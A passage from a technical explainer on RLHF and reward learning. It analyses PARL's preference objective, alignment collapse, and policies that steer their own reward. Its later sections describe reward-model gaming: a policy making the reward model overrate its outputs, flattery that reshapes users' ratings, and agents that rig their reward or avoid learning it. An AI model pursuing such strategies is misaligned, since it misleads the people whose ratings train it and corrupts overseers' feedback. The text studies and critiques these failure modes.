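$$\max_\nu\;G(\nu)=\mathbb E_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}}\big[\ell_\nu\big],\qquad \ell_\nu=y\log P_\nu(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)+(1-y)\log P_\nu(\tau_1\succ\tau_0)$$

As before, $\nu$ denotes the reward's parameters and $\theta^*(\nu)$ the parameters of its best policy. The label $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\tau_0$ and 0 if they prefer $\tau_1$, and $P_\nu$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. The log-likelihood $\ell_\nu$ is close to 0 for a confident, correct prediction, −0.69 for a 50% guess, and much lower for a confident, wrong prediction.

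Changing the reward affects this score in two ways:

$$\nabla_\nu G=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\nu\ell_\nu\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\ell_\nu\sum_{i=0,1}\sum_h\nabla_\nu\log\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary refit. For a single pair it equals

$$\big(y-P_\nu(\tau_0\succ\tau_1)\big)\big(\nabla_\nu R_\nu(\tau_0)-\nabla_\nu R_\nu(\tau_1)\big)$$

so the reward changes more when the prediction was further from the person's choice.

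PARL adds the second term, which contains the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward. PARL calculates this derivative by implicit differentiation, as it does when the designer has a utility. The term moves the policy towards clips whose comparisons the reward model predicts well. SAIL, which reduces the same problem to a single level for language models, has a similar term.

### Robot experiments

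Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on three simulated robot tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling over. In Door Open and Button Press, a robotic arm has to open a door or press a button, whose positions vary.

Simulated teachers compared clips using each task's true reward. To make them more like people, the researchers had them make some mistakes and give more weight to the end of a clip. The baselines were PEBBLE and SURF, two earlier methods for learning from preferences. PEBBLE uses pre-training and reuses past experience, and SURF adds unlabelled clips and altered copies of existing clips to PEBBLE's data.

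The results are averages over five random seeds. PARL's algorithm performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward, and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines to solve a task. After half a million steps in Door Open, its policy opened the door, while PEBBLE's still did not.

Performance here means return under the true reward, so the improvement is in behaviour and not just in predicting preferences. But the experiments don't show that the new term caused the improvement. The appendix contains no ablation, which would be a run that removes only this term. According to the appendix, the researchers also used first-order approximations, which makes it hard to tell how closely the updates followed the formula above. And they limited the extra data that SURF received, while acknowledging that more could have improved its results significantly.

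### Atari games and happy tweets

Shen and colleagues used the same preference objective with their penalty method on three Atari games. They generated preferences from each game's score and compared their method with Christiano and colleagues' method. On Seaquest, the two methods ended up with similar scores, although Christiano and colleagues' method was less stable during training. On BeamRider and MsPacman, the penalty method reached higher scores, comparable to those of an agent trained directly on the game's score. Each plotted score is an average over five consecutive episodes, which shows little about how much the results vary between training runs.

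The implementation only partly followed the objective. Training began with 576 pairs of clips, each 25 steps long, and added 16 pairs at a time. The reward model learned from the latest 3,000 pairs, so many of them could come from older policies. In policy training, the preference loss started with a weight of only 0.001, which then decayed. Shen and colleagues found that training was very sensitive to this weight and generally chose it to keep the loss stable.

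The closest thing to an ablation comes from Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets, with a second small network as the reward model. Instead of human raters, a rule-based program scored the sentiment of each text from −1 to 1 and labelled the higher-scoring of the two as preferred.

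One baseline, "Partial SGD", alternates between updating the reward model and the language model but leaves out the reward's influence on future comparisons. Another, closer to standard RLHF, trains the reward model on text from the initial language model and then freezes it. Zeng and colleagues' method produced more positive tweets than either baseline.

This is better evidence for the extra term than the robot experiments, but it still doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the method also trains the policy differently from Partial SGD, using a penalty to avoid second derivatives. The paper reports its results only in a graph of sentiment scores, because the preference objective was too hard to compute. It also prints that objective with "min" where PARL has "max". Taken literally, this would train the reward model to predict preferences as badly as possible, so a minus sign is probably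 missing.

### Stable and optimal rewards

Research on performative prediction studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank may charge higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. There are two ways to define a good set of predictions in this situation.

Predictions are stable if refitting them to the data they produce leaves them unchanged. They are optimal if no other predictions would have a lower error after people had responded to them. Applied to rewards, with $L(\nu;D)$ for the average log-likelihood of reward $\nu$ on comparisons $D$, and $D(\nu)$ for the comparisons that its own policy produces, the definitions are

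$$\nu_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\max_\nu L\big(\nu;D(\nu_{\text{stable}})\big),\qquad \nu_{\text{optimal}}\in\arg\max_\nu L\big(\nu;D(\nu)\big)$$

Repeated refitting can settle only at a stable point, while PARL searches for an optimal one. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so an optimal point can still be a bad outcome. The bank could reduce its error by charging some borrowers so much that they would almost certainly default, which would make their defaults easy to predict but would be bad lending.

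### A language model with two answers

The same thing can happen with PARL's objective. The following example, which is not from any of these papers, is simple enough to work out in full.

Suppose a language model can give answer A or answer B, and people always prefer A. Let $d$ be A's reward minus B's. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy gives A with probability $p=\sigma(d)$. Each comparison uses two independent answers from this policy.

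A pair contains one of each answer with probability $2p(1-p)$. The reward model predicts that people will prefer A with probability $\sigma(d)$, which is also $p$, so the log-likelihood is $\ln p$. In all other pairs the answers are identical. Every reward then predicts 50%, for a log-likelihood of $-\ln 2$. The average is

$$G(d)=2p(1-p)\ln p-\big(1-2p(1-p)\big)\ln 2=-\ln 2+2p(1-p)\ln(2p)$$

| Reward gap $d$ | Policy gives A | Pairs with one of each | PARL's score |
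|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | −0.75 |
| −1.7 | 15% | 26% | −1.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 36% | −0.54 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | −0.63 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3% | −0.68 |

The score is highest at a gap of about 1.2, where the policy still gives the worse answer 23% of the time. A larger gap would improve the policy and make the reward model more accurate about A and B. But it would also produce more identical pairs, on which no reward can do better than chance.

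Ordinary refitting avoids this problem because it treats the mix of pairs as fixed. The derivative of its objective is then $2p(1-p)^2$, which is always positive, so each round raises the gap and moves the policy towards A. Progress slows as mixed pairs become rare, but it never reverses. PARL adds the term $2p(1-p)(1-2p)\ln(2p)$ to this derivative. The two terms cancel at a gap of 1.2, where they are about 0.08 and −0.08.

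The extra term does more damage if the reward starts out badly wrong. When the gap is below about −1.74, the policy gives A less than 15% of the time, and PARL's gradient steps move it further towards always giving B. This happens because the reward model assigns high probability to the wrong preference in every mixed pair, so the score improves as those pairs become rarer. Ordinary refitting would instead gradually correct the mistake.

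Predicting preferences well is therefore a different goal from producing behaviour that people prefer. At a gap of 5, the reward model assigns 99.3% probability to the right answer whenever the comparison is informative, and the policy almost always gives A, but PARL's score is barely better than guessing. The two goals also differed in the BeamRider experiment described earlier, where the reward model that was worse at predicting preferences led to the better policies.

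### Raters who sometimes disagree

A defender of PARL could object that people are never this consistent. In the example, no finite reward gap fits people's choices exactly, and no finite stable point exists. Suppose instead that people choose A over B 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1.

Refitting now has a stable point at that gap. Identical pairs don't affect the fit, and a prediction of 73% fits the mixed pairs best, however rare they are. The policy also gives A 73% of the time, because the entropy bonus has a weight of 1.

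PARL's objective instead peaks at a gap of about 0.80, where the policy gives A 69% of the time. Maximizing it gives the wrong reward even with unlimited data and a correct model of human choice, because understating the gap produces more mixed pairs.

The same holds for more than two answers. If some reward matches people's choice probabilities for every pair, that reward maximises the likelihood on any set of comparisons, so it is a stable point whatever policy produced the data. Other stable points may exist if the policy never produces some of the answers, because the data then has no comparisons that could correct the reward for those answers.

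Chakraborty and colleagues' objection is stronger when no available reward can match all of people's choices. The best fit then depends on which pairs are in the data, and a reward model that was accurate for an old policy may be inaccurate for the new one. Collecting new comparisons and refitting helps keep the reward model accurate where the current policy operates. PARL's extra term also gives the designer a reason to choose a policy whose behaviour is easier to judge.

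### When the policy is deterministic

PARL's objective becomes useless if both the policy and the environment are deterministic and the robot always starts in the same place. The two clips in a pair are then always identical, so the predicted preference is 50% and the score is

$$G(\nu)=\ln\tfrac12=-\ln 2\approx-0.69$$

for every reward. With no penalty for entering the lobby, the parcel robot crosses it every time. With a penalty of 2, it takes the passage every time. PARL's objective gives both rewards the same score, even if everyone prefers the passage.

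The situation is plausible because PARL's lower level has no entropy bonus. Every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, and Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the best policy is unique.

An exact tie gives an even stranger result. With a penalty of 1.71 and an arrival reward of 10, both routes have the same discounted return, so choosing between them with a coin flip is optimal. PARL's preference model adds up rewards without discounting, so it gives the passage a total 1.71 higher and predicts that 85% of people will prefer it. Half of the pairs contain both routes. If people always prefer the passage, the score is

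$$\tfrac12\ln 0.85+\tfrac12\ln 0.5\approx-0.43$$

which is better than −0.69. The reward that sends the robot through the lobby half the time therefore beats one that always keeps it out. PARL's uniqueness assumption excludes the tie itself, but an entropy bonus can create a similar incentive by making the policy random.

Real training avoids complete collapse because starting positions vary, environments are noisy, and policies rarely reach the optimum. Zeng and colleagues set the regularisation weight to zero in the tweet experiment, and a language model's environment is deterministic because each new token is added to the text. If both texts in a pair have the same starting point, a fully optimised model would write the same text twice, leaving no difference for the objective to learn from. In that case, the improvement they found must depend on the model still writing varied tweets during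 training.

### Changing the objective

The version of the example in which people always prefer A shows which of several possible changes to PARL's objective help.

| Change | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Score the policy by the designer's utility | approaches 100% |
| Compare each answer with one from a fixed 50–50 policy | approaches 100% |
| Drop identical pairs | approaches 100% |
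| Strengthen or weaken the entropy bonus | between 50% and 82% |
| Penalise large reward gaps | between 50% and 77% |

Scoring the policy by utility is the most direct solution. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the objective is $p$, which rises with the gap. PARL's general formula allows this, and all three additional examples in its appendix use it. In one, a designer chooses where to put a workbench to which a robotic arm moves parts. The arm is rewarded for reaching the workbench smoothly, while the designer's utility is higher when the arm uses less energy.

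In such cases Chakraborty and colleagues are right that the designer must account for the policy's response. Shen and colleagues describe a similar version for reward shaping, where the designer scores the policy by its return on the original task. Zeng and colleagues also tested a utility-based problem, in which the designer places a goal on a ten-by-ten grid and cares about where the goal is and which way the agent tends to move. Partial SGD fell short of the best result there too. A drawback of this approach is that the designer needs a utility, and people often use comparisons because they don't have one.

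Comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference policy needs only comparisons. If the reference gives A half the time, then half of all pairs are mixed whatever the trained policy does. The objective becomes

$$-\tfrac12\ln2+\tfrac12\ln\sigma(d)$$

which rises with the gap. If people choose A only 73% of the time, it peaks at the correct gap of 1.

The choice of reference policy still matters. Suppose the reference gives A 90% of the time, and the learner has a KL penalty of weight 1 towards it instead of the entropy bonus. With the 73% raters, the best gap is about 0.86, because a smaller gap again produces more mixed pairs.

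A designer can avoid this by measuring how often the policy's answer beats the reference's, regardless of how predictable the result is. If people always prefer A and the reference gives A half the time, a policy that gives A with probability $p$ has a win rate of $0.25+0.5p$, counting identical answers as half a win. This is highest when the policy always gives A. The win rate is a utility built from comparisons, but the answer that maximises it can depend on the reference if people's preferences form a cycle.

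Dropping identical pairs leaves only $\ln\sigma(d)$, so the best policy again approaches always giving A. But this works less well for real language models, which can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose no two texts are identical, and both people and the reward model are indifferent between different wordings of the same answer. Then there are no identical pairs to drop, but pairs with two wordings of the same answer still score −0.69, so the best share of A goes back to 77%.

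Regularisation doesn't fix the example. A stronger entropy bonus makes the policy more random, so a larger gap can improve the predictions without making mixed pairs rare. With a weight of 5, the best gap is about 3.2, but the policy gives A only 65% of the time. A weaker bonus raises the share of A, but never above about 82%, because the best gap also shrinks. A direct penalty on large gaps lowers the share of A below 77%. Regularisation may still make training more stable or keep a language model close to its reference, but it doesn't remove the incentive to produce predictable comparisons.

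The designer can also leave out the extra term and keep refitting to new comparisons, which works in this example. Another option is to reverse the two levels and make the policy the leader.

Even so, PARL's extra term might help during training, which could explain some of the experimental results. In the two-answer example, it keeps 36% of the pairs mixed, while ordinary refitting makes mixed pairs increasingly rare. Only mixed pairs carry information about the reward, so having more of them could help a reward model learn from fewer comparisons. A designer can get this benefit without PARL's objective by collecting comparisons with a more varied policy and answering users with a separate one.

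## What happens when the policy shapes the reward it is trained on

In RLHF, the reward model trains the policy, and the policy's outputs then train the next reward model. Describing this loop as a leader-follower game requires deciding whether the reward model or the policy moves first.

### Two ways to order the loop

In PARL and in the penalty method of Shen and colleagues, the reward is the leader and the policy is the follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) reverse these roles in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, and credit this ordering to Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024).

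| | Reward leads | Policy leads |
|---|---|---|
| Leader anticipates | how the learner will respond to the reward | how retraining on the policy's outputs will change the reward model |
| Follower takes as fixed | the reward | the policy's outputs |
| Assumption about the follower | the learner finds its best policy | the reward model reaches its best fit |
| Leader maximises | the designer's utility, or the fit to preferences | the score from the retrained reward model |

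When the policy leads, its objective does not include the designer's utility, which enters only through the labels that train the reward model. In ordinary RLHF, neither the policy's updates nor the reward model's updates account for how the other will respond.

Two other papers also make the policy the leader. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues) uses a worst-case distribution of preferences as the follower, to protect training against noisy labels. In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues), which covers actor–critic learning, the follower is the critic, a second network that estimates how good the policy's actions are.

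### The steering term

Let $J(\theta,\nu)$ be the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under a reward model with parameters $\nu$, minus the KL penalty. Let $\nu^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that best fits labels on that policy's outputs. A policy that anticipates retraining maximises $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\nu^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\nu^*)}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\nu^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_\nu J(\theta,\nu^*)}_{\text{steering term}}$$

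Ordinary RLHF follows only the first part. The second part comes from the policy's influence on later reward models. Gauthier and colleagues prove that including it has the same effect as giving each output $y$ a bonus on top of its reward. If the reward model learns by squared error from true scores $U(y)$, the total is

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)+k(y)\,\big(U(y)-r(y)\big),\qquad k(y)=\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\nu r(y)$$

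Here $H$ is the Hessian of the reward model's loss and $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\nu r$ over the policy's outputs. The factor $k(y)$ measures how much raising the score of $y$ also raises the average score of the policy's outputs. Where $k(y)$ is positive, outputs that the reward model overrates lose reward and those it underrates gain it.

The correction is perfect when the reward model is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, fitted by least squares without regularisation. Then $k(y)=1$ for every output, and $\tilde r(y)=U(y)$. The constant lets the model shift all its scores together, so at the best fit its average score on the policy's outputs equals their average true value. The policy therefore can't raise its average score without producing better outputs.

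### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, training can result in what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs does not bring it back.

In an invented example, a reply of $y$ hundred words is worth $4y-y^2$, so 200 words is best. The reward model can only award $w$ points per hundred words, and a penalty of $y^2/8$ stands in for the KL penalty. For a given $w$, the policy's best length is $y=4w$, while the reward model's best fit to replies of length $y$ is $w=4-y$. If the policy and reward model both update in small steps, they settle at 320 words and 0.8 points per hundred words. A reply of that length is worth 2.56, compared with 4 for a 200-word reply.

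The reward model also scores them at 2.56, which is correct, but it overrates longer replies and underrates shorter ones. It scores a 330-word reply at 2.64 when the true value is 2.31, and a 310-word reply at 2.48 when the true value is 2.79. Only the penalty stops the policy from writing still longer replies. A policy that accounts for retraining maximises $4y-y^2-y^2/8$, so it writes 178-word replies with a true value of 3.95.

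Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model, in which ordinary training overshoots the best point. They also show that the reward model scores the final outputs correctly, or slightly too low if it uses weight decay, so checking it only on the current policy's outputs could miss the problem.

### Testing the correction

The exact steering term requires an inverse Hessian, so Gauthier and colleagues tested a simpler correction. It replaces $k(y)$ with $\gamma\|\nabla_\nu r(y)\|^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the correction's strength.

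In the first test, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true utility was a narrow peak with a height of 10. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training first approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected version converged near it. The pattern held across five random seeds.

Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse even without the correction. Training the small reward model on every sample collected so far did too, although enlarging its memory from 1 to 500 samples didn't reliably help. The formula predicts the benefit of a larger model, because no correction is needed when the reward model matches the true utility.

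The test also gave the corrected policy direct access to the true utility, an advantage unrelated to anticipation. Its objective is $(1-c)\,r(y)+c\,U(y)$, where $c=\gamma\|\nabla_\nu r(y)\|^2$, whereas ordinary training never uses $U(y)$ directly. Because a squared norm can't be negative, the simplified correction always penalises overrated outputs, while the exact term can reward an overrated output if producing it raises the scores of others.

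The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short replies to one prompt, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely. One version of the correction used the true preferences to calculate how much the reward model overrated each reply. The other estimated this from the change in the reward model's scores at its last update. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

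| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences vs ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction with estimates vs ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True preferences vs estimates | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

A developer could use only the version with estimates, and its advantage is small. It won 30% of the comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest. The version with true preferences had access to them for all eight replies in each round, while ordinary RLHF got a label only for the reply it chose.

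No people took part in the experiment. The "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the same 1-billion-parameter model, which scored each reply by how predictable the text was to it. Predictability is a poor stand-in for human judgement and has no obvious connection to truthfulness. Some of the wins may also reflect caution. The model trained with true preferences declined to answer a question about which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the ordinary one correctly replied that none do. The experiment ran on a laptop with one random seed and trained only the last layer of the reward model. It shows that the correction can help in a small system, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

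### Learning that an agent can rig

Anticipating how a reward will change can also cause serious problems. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward while acting to maximise whatever reward it ends up learning. The paper models reward learning as a rule $P(R\mid h)$, which gives the probability of each reward $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations.

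The learning is riggable if the agent can change the reward it expects to learn. It is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. A stricter condition is that the learning is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world settle the right reward and the agent's actions only affect what it finds out about them. Otherwise it is influenceable.

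In the paper's main example, a child chooses which parent to ask first about a career, then adopts the career that parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward, and success as a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what they both think, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the learning is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

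Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The learning is riggable, and the child asks the mother. It would ask her even if doing so lost it 1 point under both rewards, because it would still get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both the banker reward (10 against 9) and the doctor reward (1 against 0), so the child gives up a point under either reward in order to adopt the easier one.

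The agent can also avoid learning which reward is intended. In a small grid world, Armstrong and colleagues let an agent walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. Until it asks, however, its reward is an even mixture of the doctor reward, which gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and another that gives 10 for reaching the money. Going straight to the money then earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking would leave it with less than 1, so it never asks. Under the doctor reward, it gets −0.1, when walking to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

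Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% whether it swaps or not, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

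Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy: the agent learns the reward it would have learned had it followed a fixed default policy. In the grid world, the default was to ask the mother, and the agent with this rule went straight to the career she would have named. The remedy works only if the agent can correctly infer what would have happened under the default. They also warn that any process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, including most practical forms of human oversight.

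### When does anticipation help?

By Armstrong and colleagues' definition, retraining a reward model is riggable whenever the policy's choice of outputs changes the reward that retraining is expected to produce. A reward model that can represent the true utility and has enough data on every kind of output ends up the same whatever the policy does, but a small one trained on recent outputs depends on which outputs the policy chose. So the conditions that led to collapse in the ten-dimensional simulation also let a policy steer its reward.

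Gauthier and colleagues are inconsistent about what a policy would do with that power. They mainly argue that anticipation makes the policy correct the reward model's errors. But they also note that the steering term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them, and in an appendix they describe flattery as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model.

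Whether correction or steering dominates depends on how the labels constrain later rewards. In the least-squares case, the policy can change the reward model but can't gain from inflated scores, because the model's average score must match the average true value of the same outputs. The child has no such constraint because nobody compares the parent's answer with the value of the career. Correction should dominate when accurate labels cover the outputs that earn the reward and the reward model is refit closely to those labels. The policy gains more from steering when labels on some outputs determine the reward for others that nobody checks.

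Comparisons weaken the constraint even when the labels are accurate. Suppose the reference model writes replies with no bullet points, reply A has one and reply B has ten. People prefer A to the reference reply 99% of the time and B 98% of the time. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points per bullet. Without a KL penalty, the three approaches give:

| | Share of B | Points per bullet | Average reward |
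|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the better reply | 0% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 100% | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Anticipate retraining | about 33% | 2.1 | 8.4 |

Ordinary RLHF converges on B because any positive reward per bullet favours it. Anticipation reduces B's share but doesn't eliminate it, because giving the worse reply a third of the time raises the average reward from 4.6 to 8.4. B then earns 21 points, though a 98% preference justifies only 3.9. This error barely affects the Bradley–Terry fit, because 21 points predicts a preference of almost 100%, which is close to 98%.

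The labels must also be accurate. In the least-squares case, $U$ is whatever score the rater gives. If raters see only part of the behaviour, as with the assistant that hid its error messages, a policy that anticipates retraining will maximise their mistaken scores, even though it corrects the reward model's errors.

### Oscillation and concentration

Policies can shape their own training without anticipating anything. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study identity preference optimisation, a method like DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the probability that the policy's reply beats a reply from some sampling distribution, minus a KL penalty. In practice developers often take new comparisons from the latest policy and also update the reference model to match it. Chen and colleagues describe this with

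$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

where $w_t(y)$ is how often $y$ beats a sampled reply and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The reference stays fixed when $\alpha=0$ and follows the policy completely when $\alpha=1$. A second setting, $\lambda$, is the share of samples that come from the current policy.

With cyclic preferences the policy may never settle. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 75% prefer C to A, and all samples come from the current policy. Giving each reply a third of the time is a balance point. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around it if

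$$\alpha^2+\frac{\lambda^2}{48\,\beta^2}>1$$

where the 48 comes from the 75% majorities. With a fixed reference, this happens when $\beta$ is below about 0.14. With $\alpha=0.9$ the threshold rises to 0.33, and with $\alpha=1$ no KL weight is large enough to prevent it. For any preferences, they guarantee convergence if $\alpha$ is small enough and $\beta$ is large enough relative to $\lambda$. In this example with $\alpha=0.9$, the guarantee requires $\beta$ to be above about 2.2.

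When people's preferences form a clear ranking, the policy instead concentrates on the top reply. Suppose there are two replies, 73% of people prefer A, $\beta=1$ and the original reference gives each reply half the time. The policy ends up giving A 56% of the time if $\alpha=0$, 91% if $\alpha=0.9$ and always if $\alpha=1$. Unlike alignment collapse, this concentration favours the reply that most people prefer, but if $\alpha=1$, the 27% who prefer B never see it.

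Chen and colleagues simulated these updates with preferences built from human ratings of four replies per prompt. Many of the 118 cyclic cases oscillated, and concentration increased with $\alpha$ in the 4,924 cases with a clear ranking. The simulations applied the formula directly, without training a language model. The cycles were partly artificial, because the researchers compared each pair of replies on a single quality, such as helpfulness, picked at random for that pair.

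### Policies that change people's preferences

So far people's preferences have stayed the same while the policy and the reward model changed. An assistant that people use every day may change what they like. If the true score also depends on the policy, the gradient of the average score has a further part:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[U_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb E\big[U_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta U_\theta(y)\big]$$

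The last term rewards the policy for making people easier to please. Gauthier and colleagues hold $U$ fixed, so their steering term doesn't include this effect.

Suppose people at first rate candid replies 6 and flattering ones 5. After a month of flattery they get used to it, and rate flattering replies 8 and candid ones 4. With one rating a month, a year of candour earns 12 × 6 = 72 points and a year of flattery earns 5 + 11 × 8 = 93. A policy that maximizes the year's total will therefore flatter, even if the reward model predicts every rating perfectly. By people's original ratings, the year of flattery is worth only 12 × 5 = 60 points, compared with 72 for candour.

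A policy optimised only for current ratings would stay candid, but it isn't safe either. If it flatters people for a month by accident, their ratings change, and later reward models favour flattery. Candour and flattery are both stable points of the loop, and which one the loop reaches depends on the starting policy.

The counterfactual remedy would judge the assistant by the ratings people would have given under a default policy. If that policy is candid, this rules out the flattery. But the assistant also gets no credit for changes people welcome, such as coming to enjoy harder books after a good teacher's advice. Cai and colleagues describe a more flexible model in which people's values are a hidden state that changes over time, and the designer's utility covers the whole sequence of states and actions. The designer then has to decide which changes in values count as improvements, and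 comparisons between single replies contain no information about that.

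## Does a reward designed for one learner work for another?

With a lobby penalty of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the parcel robot takes the service passage because it returns 7.29 and the lobby returns 7. Suppose the designer replaces the robot with a newer model that has a discount factor of 0.85. The lobby now returns 6.5 and the passage 6.14, so the new robot crosses the lobby, although the reward and the building have not changed.

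Designers reuse a reward designed for one learner on another whenever they switch algorithms or settings. Researchers also do this when they compare algorithms on the same task, and the comparison is unfair if the reward suits one algorithm better than the others.

### A grid with food and water

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well a reward designed for one learner works for another. They used a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid from the optimal reward problem, where thirst prevents eating and the designer's utility is the number of steps without hunger. In their version, episodes last 200 steps, the agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step.

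A reward in this task consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1, then removed rewards that obviously encoded the wrong task, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and ranked the rewards by the agents' total utility during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

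They also ranked 107 expert-written rewards under each of four algorithms: Q-learning and three that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
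| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Four other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.07, two rewards keep their order only about 54% of the time, ignoring ties.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score averages only ten agents and many rewards may be about equally good or equally useless. In one case, with the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), DDQN agents averaged a total of 232,055 and A2C agents averaged 107. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 agents, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

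The best reward also changed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with the plain utility, (0, 0, 1, 1). Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 did best with (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), even though this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the plain utility over a fixed 200 steps. It is the plain utility multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step.

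### Thirty expert designers

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Most were graduate students. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain utility, but 97% of participants added something to it.

More than half (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly for at least some positions of the food and water.

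One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. The resulting rewards were 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and −1 for both. This ranks individual states sensibly, but a learner adds up rewards over time. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, with no discounting. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step. At the food, it would get 1 per step for about ten steps before becoming thirsty, a gain of 10 × 0.7 = 7 over staying at the water. It would then have to walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step, a loss of 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 by the same comparison, so it does better by drinking forever and never eating.

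Most participants (83%) ranked states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of those 30% warned that an agent might collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's reward, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but had this flaw when they were in opposite corners.

A reward can also encode the task correctly and still suit only some algorithms. The researchers measured this kind of overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one participant rejected a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

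This test is demanding because it ignores the algorithm the participant chose, and with several rewards and three algorithms, some large gaps will appear by chance. The study also covers only one small grid, where success is easy to count. Rewards with more than four numbers can be overfit in more ways, but designers on real projects have more than an hour to notice overfitting.

### The cheapest bonus is fragile

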